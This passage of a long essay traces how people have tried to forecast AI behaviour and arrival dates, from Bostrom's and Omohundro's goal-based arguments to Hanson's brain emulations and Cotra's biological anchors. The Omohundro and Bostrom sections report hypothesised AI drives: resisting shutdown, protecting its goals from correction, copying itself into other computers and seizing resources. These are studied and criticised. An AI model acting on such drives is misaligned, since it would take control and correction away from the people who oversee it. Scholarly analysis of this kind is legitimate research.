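| Sandberg | How quickly technology spreads between groups | Little, unless AI can replace human specialists |
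| Nielsen | Unsolved problems in physics and computer science, and human institutions | Little; the limits he described bind any AI |
| Chislenko | The complexity of civilisation, which nobody can adequately model | Little |
| Sullivan | The speed of change, and how well the observer keeps up | Little; he thought all minds could understand the same things |

Of these nine, only Vinge and Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle to prediction was the strangeness of the new minds. Most of the others would have expected prediction to be hard even if the machines thought exactly as people do, because they would still arrive in large numbers, in an economy that nobody could forecast. Only Bostrom thought a mind unlike ours might be easier to predict than a human one, since it would lack the human tendency to change its purposes.

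## Predicting an AI from its goals instead of by human analogy, 1999–2019

Over the two decades after 1998, Bostrom and others turned his suggestion about minds unlike ours into a method of prediction. The forecaster asks what the machine is trying to achieve and what would help it get there, rather than what a person would do in its place. Any gain in predictability has to come from this reasoning about goals, because giving up the human analogy only takes evidence away.

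### Where human motives come from

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured all possible minds as points in a space, with human minds forming a small, tight cluster. In his example, the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different because we compare them only with other people, but their brains had nearly the same structure. He took another example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed an insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist treated her attractiveness as a property she had regardless of who was looking, but it depends on how human minds work, and nothing in such a creature's evolution would make it desire her.

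Natural selection favoured human ancestors who looked for food, avoided injury, protected their children and cared about their reputation. An intelligent alien would probably share some of these motives, because it would have evolved too. A machine need not have any of them. Bostrom could easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake, was to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thought engineers would find it easier to build an AI with such a goal than one with human values. This guess about engineering doesn't follow from the point about evolution, and he made it before anyone had trained large language models on human writing.

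### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In 1998 Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman mind's outward behaviour might follow simple rules. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explained how, using an imagined chess game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky played too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either. His belief that Kasparov is better would affect only his prediction of how the game will end.

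He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where they started, but he does need to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well and knows the roads. This combination of uncertainty about actions and confidence about results is called Vingean uncertainty.

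An invented example puts numbers on it. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A novice plays a grandmaster and, at every turn, considers eight replies equally likely. The uncertainty about each reply is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Over forty moves, this comes to 120 bits, or more than 10³⁶ possible sequences. Yet the novice is 99% sure of losing. If we ignore draws, the uncertainty about the result is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits.

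Now suppose the opponent chooses among the same eight replies by rolling an eight-sided die. The novice still faces 3 bits of uncertainty per move, but expects to win with, say, 90% probability. His forecasts of the moves are the same as before, but his forecast of the result is nearly the opposite. If a grandmaster surprises him with a move that looks bad, it is probably better than it looks, but if the die picks such a move, it is probably just bad. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not make the same move forecasts for both opponents and still expect different results, because it could calculate the result from the probabilities of the moves. The novice can do so only because he cannot follow the moves to the end of the game.

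The example also shows that how much an opponent's nature matters depends on what one is trying to predict. Suppose the novice thinks a grandmaster and a die-roller equally likely. The novice's chance of losing is then 54.5%, with a variance of 0.248. Learning which opponent it is resolves about 80% of the uncertainty about the result (the variance falls to 0.050 on average), but none of the uncertainty about the next move.

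Vinge's principle is the related claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, limits this to domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by copying them. The principle fails in noughts and crosses because an ordinary person already knows the best moves.

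One reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing remarkable in this. With a thermostat set to 20°C, we can predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The comparison shows that we can predict even an unintelligent system from its goal, but the system must correct for whatever pushes it off target and have enough power to do so. For example, a thermostat cannot keep a room at 20°C if the boiler is too small.

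Predicting from goals works unusually well in chess, because the rules define winning exactly and allow only three outcomes. Most goals leave much more undetermined. A passenger who knows that his friend wants to reach the airport can't infer from this whether the friend will break the speed limit. The method also works best when one side is much stronger. If two players are equally strong, and we again ignore draws, there is a full bit of uncertainty about the result, even though everyone knows that both want to win.

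### Omohundro's AI drives

So far the forecaster has needed to know the goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would lead to much the same behaviour. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in a conference volume in 2008, used "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave a short version of the argument in a March 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009):

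1. An intelligent system takes the actions it expects to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and whatever the design.
2. Better software would improve everything it does later, so it will try to improve itself and will treat any barrier as a problem to solve.
3. A careless change could damage its goals permanently, so it will first study itself and state those goals clearly.
4. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so it will remove them.
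5. A future self with different goals would not serve the present ones, so it will protect its goals from change.
6. It can achieve nothing once someone has switched it off or destroyed it, so it will protect itself.
7. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so it will acquire them.

The fourth step relies on a theorem from economics. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, it behaves as if it assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility. An agent that breaks these conditions can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles without ever being better off. Omohundro noted that evolution and markets create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that a competitor currently exploits, whereas a machine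 that examines its own design would look for all of its weaknesses.

His example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Although he compared the robot to a human, his argument doesn't assume that it has human motives. The argument therefore adds a new reason for escape to Vinge's example of the prisoner in the house, because a machine that doesn't mind confinement may still leave if it can play more chess outside.

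Omohundro claimed that this held for AI of any design. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a project at Utrecht University, objected that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of positions the program searches. A program that considers only positions cannot decide to defend its power supply. That is correct for Deep Blue at any speed. But Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, was discussing a machine that knows it will play no chess once someone turns it off. The forecast therefore depends on the machine's design, specifically on whether the machine represents itself as part of the world.

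### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom stated these ideas more carefully in a 2012 paper. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could understand human ethics perfectly and still not be inclined to follow it.

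The thesis rules out assuming that a sufficiently wise machine will be kind, but it gives no probabilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic. That may be right about evolved minds, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a machine in which the two are separate. The objection matters more for estimating how likely strange goals are, because they could be possible at every level of intelligence and still be rare among the machines that people actually build.

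An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues only because it helps achieve something else. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that a few such goals would be useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

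Bostrom attached exceptions to most of them. Software that can copy itself freely might have no reason to preserve any one copy, as long as something with its goals survives. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom gave the sea squirt as an example of an animal that cuts back on thinking. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

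The argument about resources gives a reason, missing from Bostrom's 1998 forecast, why a superintelligence would colonise space. Expanding with spacecraft that copy themselves takes so few resources that it is worthwhile even for an agent that hardly values gaining more. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips might still use more and more resources to check that it had made 32. Bostrom limited the forecast to a superintelligence without serious rivals. If others had already taken the available territory, a latecomer might have nowhere to expand.

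He described three ways to predict what would motivate a superintelligence:

| Basis for prediction | What the forecaster uses | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The goal the makers want the machine to have | They can build that goal in, and it stays stable |
| Inheritance | The motives of the person whose brain the machine copies | Copying, running and enhancing the emulation does not corrupt them |
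| Convergent instrumental reasons | Almost nothing about the final goal | The agent reasons well about means, the means really help in its situation, and no other value or cost outweighs them |

Prediction from design resembles the 1998 track hypothesis but is more cautious. Prediction from inheritance keeps the human analogy and works better the more closely the machine resembles a person. Only the last approach, prediction from convergent instrumental reasons, can be used to forecast the behaviour of a mind wholly unlike ours whose purpose is unknown. Bostrom thought this approach would become more useful as agents became more intelligent, because they would be better at recognising which means serve their ends. This partly reverses Vinge's view, though Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence's specific actions would remain hard to predict.

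The convergent approach predicts an agent's means much better than its ends. Suppose a forecaster thinks ten final goals are equally likely, and an agent with any of them would gather resources. The forecaster's uncertainty about the goal is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and watching the agent gather resources doesn't reduce it, because the agent would do so under any of the ten goals. Yet the final goal determines whether the resources go to hospitals or to computing the digits of pi.

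### When usefulness fails to predict behaviour

Cooperation, like gathering resources, helps with many goals, and some critics concluded that advanced AI would therefore behave ethically. Others thought resources were so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tested these claims in a mathematical model. In their model, an agent acts in a universe divided into regions. Its resources determine what it can do in each region, and it chooses the plan that leads to the final state it values most.

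Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region, and a plan there would eventually produce at least as many resources as it used, as solar panels produce the energy it took to make them. Carrying out the plan never leaves the agent worse off, and benefits it whenever the extra resources are useful elsewhere. A strong agent therefore has a reason to exploit regions it is indifferent to, including any where people live. It trades only while trade brings more than taking things by force. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, including that the agent always finds the best plan. But the model does show that the disagreement about cooperation depends on how strong the agent is compared with everyone else and whether it values what it would destroy.

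Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asked how much one could predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. He treated the agent's utilities as random, without favouring any outcome, and counted an agent as more powerful when it could bring about a wider range of results. Under these assumptions, survival and free information usually count as gains in power, and power is useful to most agents. He also proved that no such measure can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent will prefer.

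His proof uses an example with four possible outcomes, in which an agent chooses between two situations. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1, so it prefers to rule out the bad outcome, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, so it prefers to make the good outcome more likely, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. A forecaster who doesn't know which sort of agent is more common can't say which choice is more likely.

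Tarsney thought convergence would be more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. It would be relatively little help in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents have rivals and seeking power is risky. The approach is therefore most useful if a single superintelligence pulls far ahead, which forecasters have to predict separately.

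An agent might not pursue power even when power would clearly be useful to it. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Forecasting that AI systems will seize power therefore also requires assuming that they will lack values strong enough to stop them. This is an assumption about their final goals, and the convergence argument was supposed to work without one. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of convergence, concedes that knowing only the direction in which convergence pushes an agent gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

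### Whether a superhuman mind would be a goal-seeker

Omohundro and Bostrom replaced the assumption that AI would have human motives with the assumption that it would pursue a coherent goal. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined this new assumption by dividing Omohundro's thesis into two claims. They considered it nearly certain that an ordinary AI design could develop the drives he described, but the claim that it very probably would needed several premises he had not defended.

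Armstrong and his co-authors used humans as a possible counterexample. If an AI could have any motivation a person has, and nearly all motivations lead to Omohundro's drives, then people should show those drives too. But many people don't try to become more rational, and some turn down powerful careers. To keep the strong claim, one must say either that superintelligent AI systems will have different motives from these people, or that the same people would develop the drives if made superintelligent. Armstrong and his co-authors found both plausible but saw no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper.

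They also doubted that inconsistent agents would feel much pressure to become consistent. People buy overpriced warranties, but they rarely let anyone exploit the same weakness repeatedly. An agent might reasonably accept such small losses because becoming a strict utility maximiser is more dangerous. It would then give no weight to anything it forgot to include in its utility function, and might lose that value permanently. The pressure would be strongest under fierce competition, where rivals look for every weakness. Any sequence of decisions can also be described as maximising some utility function, however odd. This helps predict behaviour only if the function is fairly simple, and the AI systems of interest might have goals as complicated as human morality.

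Armstrong and colleagues kept Omohundro's model of an idealised agent and compared it to supply and demand curves, which describe simplified buyers and sellers but still help economists reason about real ones. A designer can start from the idealised agent and explain how and why a particular system would behave differently. This is a sensible use of the model, but the rest of the forecast then has to come from facts about the particular system. Evidence on whether real systems pursue coherent goals came only later, from language models.

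Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London, questioned the assumption that an AI would have a human-like sense of self. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) considered minds that nobody could produce just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous, which recalls Vinge's strong superhumanity. He thought that both the benevolent and the psychopathic machines of popular fiction reflected the values of modern Western society. Evolution has given people the sense of being a single, lasting self, separate from the world and afraid of its own extinction, but software need not have it. Shanahan imagined a society of AI systems that regularly split and merge, passing on their memories, but remain separate long enough to complete a train of thought. They could do science, but questions of personal survival would mean little to them.

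Shanahan saw no reason to expect such a mind to reproduce or modify itself. If it were the only possible kind of superhuman AI, the intelligence explosion would stop after one step. But a mind without a self might still have a goal in the world. By Omohundro's reasoning, self-improvement would then help it achieve that goal, so Shanahan's forecast holds only for a mind without such a goal.

He also suggested that the space of possible minds might be less varied than Yudkowsky believed, because creative thought may require many parallel processes organised in a particular way. If so, forecasters would have fewer kinds of mind to consider. But he said he was not making an empirical prediction, and he doubted whether people had the concepts to understand all the alternatives. Anyone who shares that doubt cannot simply assign probabilities to a list of possible minds, because the list may omit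 the right one.

### Arguments that prediction is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction. The argument in Yampolskiy (2019), *Unpredictability of AI*, runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
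3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The conclusion is that nobody can predict every decision precisely and consistently, which leaves open the possibility that someone could predict 99 out of 100. It also applies only to unaided people. An engineer with a second copy of the system might learn the system's decision by running the copy first, without becoming more intelligent.

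The argument does not rule out predicting outcomes, because its second step does not work for them. A passenger can correctly predict that the car will reach the airport without knowing how to drive there. Yampolskiy accepted that outcomes could still be predictable. He wrote that the developers of chess and Go programs could not foresee individual moves but did foresee that their programs would try to win. He also thought all sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on the same instrumental goals. He concluded from his theorem that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

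He also quoted Arbital's point that a machine less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching among options that humans rarely consider. If so, an AI with unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses could be hard to predict long before it was superintelligent.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went further and suggested that predicting the behaviour of highly intelligent AI may be impossible. They argued that no intelligent agent can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. A procedure that predicted whether an AI would act safely would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself and learn its own decision in advance. They took that to be impossible and concluded that no such procedure can exist.

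They discussed several replies. One was that designers might prevent the AI from running the procedure on itself, and another was that the predictor might be more complex than the AI without being intelligent, but they thought neither promising. They gave more weight to the reply that safety needs only a high probability. People often predict their own decisions fairly well, for example that they won't eat ice cream tonight, so the argument rules out only certainty. It may not rule out certainty in every case. A chess program that checks every move against the rules before playing it will certainly make only legal moves, whatever it calculates. The program could know this about itself and still have to work out which legal move to play.

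They also acknowledged the limits of an earlier result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. Likewise, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will work as a calculator, but engineers can still build reliable calculators because they need to check only the programs they intend to use.

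The essay's most damaging objection is to the method's starting point, the claim to know the machine's goals. If a goal is only a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, the forecaster must already know the behaviour to identify the goal. Knowing the goal would solve the problem if engineers wrote it directly into the machine, but they do not build the leading systems that way. Those systems acquire whatever goals they have through training, and good performance in training is consistent with more than one goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagined a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers may conclude that its goal is to solve mazes, but when someone gives it red paint, it starts to cover the floor with it.

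## Human brains as a model for forecasting AI, 1997–2022

Nobody can yet tell what a trained machine's goals are from its design, but people know a lot about human goals, so several forecasters deliberately used the human brain as a model, in two different ways. Hanson assumed that the first machines to match people would be copies of particular people, and worked out how an economy full of them would run. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra took only one quantity from the brain, the amount of computing it does, and used it to estimate when machines would catch up.

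### How a brain emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom described the procedure in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from the University of Oxford. In outline:

1. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice in enough detail to show single synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and records its type, its connections and how strong they are.
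3. Neuroscientists supply a model of each type of cell, which gives the signals it sends out for any signals coming in and how the cell changes as a result.
4. A computer runs all these models together, linked to a simulated body or a robot.

Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it thinks, just as a new computer can run an old computer's programs by imitating its chips, even if nobody remembers how the programs work. But the engineers do have to know how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second to reproduce only the timing of neurons' firing, and about 10²² to also reproduce the electrical activity along each cell's branches. Both figures are far above most estimates of the useful computing a brain does, because an emulation has to copy the brain's mechanism, while another kind of AI only has to perform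 the same tasks.

In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram covers only the first two steps.

### An economy of copied people

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed forecast based on this technology. He assumed that emulations, which he called "ems", have ordinary human psychology but differ from people in a few of their circumstances. Copying a trained em costs almost nothing, and an em can run faster or slower than a person at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. It also needs hardware, electricity and cooling instead of food and housing. Hanson then applied standard economics and findings about human behavior from psychology and other fields to these assumptions.

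His best-known result is that wages fall to about the cost of running an em. The argument is short, and invented numbers make it easier to follow:

1. An em accountant can earn $60 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run.
2. Anyone who makes another copy gains $59 an hour, because the copy arrives fully trained.
3. The copies compete for the same work, so the wage falls. Suppose it halves whenever the number of accountants quadruples.
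4. Copying pays as long as the wage is above $1. It stops once the wage has fallen by a factor of 60, by which time the number of accountants has grown by a factor of 60², or 3,600.

If there were 1,000 accountants at the start, there are now 3.6 million, and their total pay has risen from $60,000 to $3.6 million an hour. The economy is much larger, but each worker barely covers his running costs. Cheaper hardware doesn't help him, because if running costs halve, the wage halves too, and the number of accountants quadruples.

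For most of history, human wages stayed near subsistence for a similar reason, since population grew whenever food allowed. Wages rose in industrial economies because output grew faster than families could raise children. Ems would not have that protection, because factories can make computers as fast as they make anything else.

The result requires competition, no effective limit on copying, and at least one good accountant who agrees to be copied at that wage. Even if 999 out of 1,000 refused, copies of the last one could fill every post. Biological accountants could not charge much more than $1 an hour either, so Hanson expected humans to live on investments, pensions or charity.

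This argument depends very little on human psychology. It would work just as well for a machine with wholly alien motives, provided that the machine did the accounts, cost $1 an hour to run and could be copied freely. The forecast follows from cheap copying, although it sounds more than any of the others like a result of picturing AI as people.

Other parts of the book do depend on human minds. Hanson expected employers to be so selective that most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and he thought copies of the same person would trust one another and act together like a clan. People become less flexible with age, so ems would eventually have to retire and make way for younger copies. An employer might also copy a well-rested em, have the copy work for a few hours and then end it to save the cost of letting it rest. Whether an em would agree to this depends on how people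 feel about death, and Hanson thought many would come to see ending a copy as forgetting an afternoon.

This is far more detail than anyone has derived for an unfamiliar kind of mind. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) contains a small example of the difference. It expresses doubt that an AI could take over the world through a strategy no human had thought of, but considers such surprises more plausible if the AI is "very alien".

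### Would ems stay human, and would they come first?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who reviewed the book in 2016, doubted that ems would remain human for long. Their owners would hold them as software and have strong reasons to edit them, for instance by removing the wish to do anything except work. Hanson replied that brains are too tangled for anyone to change much without breaking them. He also expected the em economy to double every month or so and the em era to last only a year or two, which would leave little time for redesign. This second reply is weakened by Hanson's assumption that a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, which would give em neuroscientists about a thousand years of thinking time per calendar year.

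Editing may not be necessary. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that owners would choose very docile people to copy, and that the result would be closer to slavery than to the lively society in the book. Hanson answered that employers today don't find their most productive workers among the most docile. That is true of people who can resign, but it's less clear whether it would be true of ems who cannot.

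A more basic objection is that engineers might build a brain-inspired AI before anyone finished an emulation, because the cell models and brain scans that an emulation needs would also teach them how parts of the brain work. Bostrom raised this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hanson thought other routes to human-level AI were much slower. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. If that rate held, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total.

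That estimate now looks poor. Ten years after the book appeared, AI systems not copied from a brain do much of the world's programming, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's detailed predictions about clans, retirement and short-lived copies depend on ems coming first, so they become less useful as that becomes less likely. The argument about wages still holds because it doesn't require ems.

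### From the retina to a date

A forecaster who uses the brain only as a yardstick estimates how many operations per second it performs, then extends the trend in computer hardware to find the year when computers will match it. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose work he could best compare with a program. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote in 1997, he estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions per second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its power at 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected cheap computers to reach it in the 2020s.

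Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach this level in 2023.

These estimates differ by a factor of 200, but steady exponential growth makes such errors look harmless. If computing power doubles every T years, an error by a factor of F moves the date by

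T × log₂ F.

If computing power doubles every year, a factor of 200 moves the forecast date by less than eight years, and a factor of 1,000 moves it by ten. If it doubles every two and a half years, as in Cotra's later model, a factor of 1,000 moves the date by 25 years.

The hardware forecasts held up fairly well. Moravec predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and they did in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). In 2023 the fastest consumer graphics card cost about $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision, which is close to Moravec's later figure and about 1/250 of Kurzweil's. But Moravec had also expected human-level AI in about 2010, as soon as the hardware was available, and the supercomputers of 2008 were far from achieving it.

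Kurzweil extended his curve well past human equivalence, to 2059. Yudkowsky recalled asking him at a talk in about 2004 why Moore's law would stay on the same track once machines could do the research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that their faster research was what would keep it on track. His dates after human equivalence therefore assume that the curve would not change when machines took over research, the event at the centre of the singularity debate.

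### Cotra's biological anchors

By 2020 the leading AI systems were neural networks that took far more computation to train than to run. Moravec's comparison did not account for training computation. Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a new model around it and warned that the model's numbers were "very much in flux" (*Draft report on AI timelines*, 2020). The model forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined in an AXRP interview as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021).

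Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the model's two halves in detail. In the first, Cotra estimated how many FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She looked for biological processes that had "trained" a human brain, or that suggested how large a comparable network would be, and called them anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
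|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much as a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
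| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on how much computation a human brain performs as it grows. Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the brain's power in Cotra's model as roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate considerably, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm.

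For the neural network anchors, the cost is roughly

FLOP per second of experience × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example.

The last factor is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a program that guesses the next word, but it might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra allowed anything from one second to 10⁹ seconds and considered this her largest source of uncertainty.

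The highest median training requirement, from the evolution anchor, is ten trillion times the lowest, from the lifetime anchor.

In the second half of the model, Cotra estimated when someone could afford the computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Combining the halves gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

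In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her estimate of the starting price of computing and had seen faster progress than she expected. Her most important change was to the target, because she now thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would soon lead to the other capabilities she was forecasting, and that programmers might train such an AI with short-horizon feedback. None of these reasons involved a new measurement of the brain.

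### Watts and operations

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was mistaken, whichever anchor it used. He pointed out that nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with about 20 watts, the power a brain runs on, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it.

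On his account, the date depends on how much hardware there is, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at each level of knowledge, but only the amount of hardware has a graph. Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought a steady rate of improvement misrepresented how knowledge contributes. Such a rate implies that programmers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016, with 8 to 16 times its computing power, but nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks that deep. This is a good objection to the steady rate, though Cotra had considered breakthroughs separately.

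He also noted that the forecast was thirty years away, as forecasts of AI traditionally are.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set limits on when transformative AI will arrive. He argued that if an extremely wasteful route to it becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one by then. The calculation therefore gives a soft upper bound, and it doesn't matter much whether the eventual machine resembles a brain. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) added that Moravec's forecast deserved more credit. He thought a prediction of 2010 to 2020, made in 1988, compared well with the usual view that such AI was nowhere near.

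The bound holds only if the wasteful route works. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that networks like GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would stop improving not far above its level. Karnofsky thought something close to those networks would probably work. Later developments support Karnofsky's view, since developers have kept improving descendants of those networks with more computation, although they have also added new kinds of training. However, Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and he was right about the direction of the error in her forecast.

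Reading the date as an upper bound makes the method harder to refute but less informative. Arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2045 would both be consistent with that bound, and a government would want to know which to expect.

### The number that mattered

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) attributed most of the error to the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra had expected a gain of about 30% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, later put the figure at about 200%, a tripling every year. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because she thought progress on a broad task would be harder. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

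A simplified version of the model compares the compute used to train GPT-3, about 10²³ FLOP, with the weighted average of Cotra's anchors, which is close to 10³⁵. How long it takes to close this gap of twelve orders of magnitude depends on the growth of effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

| Assumed growth of effective computing | Years to close the gap from 2020 | Date |
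|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 31 | 2051 |
| 5.6-fold a year (the same, but algorithms improve threefold) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold a year (Epoch AI's figures for everything) | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander reports a more careful calculation by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got 2030.

Economic growth has not sped up tenfold, so none of the medians has been confirmed, but the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, already looks wrong. If effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, it would have reached about 10²⁹ FLOP by late 2026, past that anchor's 10²⁸. Cotra has continued to revise her forecasts, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the ones she had made for software engineering a month or so earlier already felt "much too conservative".

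The spread of the anchors mattered less than it seemed to. With Cotra's weights, the standard deviation of their medians is about three orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about eight years at her growth rate. Her estimate of algorithmic progress made a difference of fifteen years. Alexander likewise found that keeping only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days gave almost the same date. Even if Cotra had known in 2020 that the required amount was exactly 10³⁵ FLOP, her growth rates would still have given a date of about 2050.

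## Equations for self-improving AI, 1985–2024

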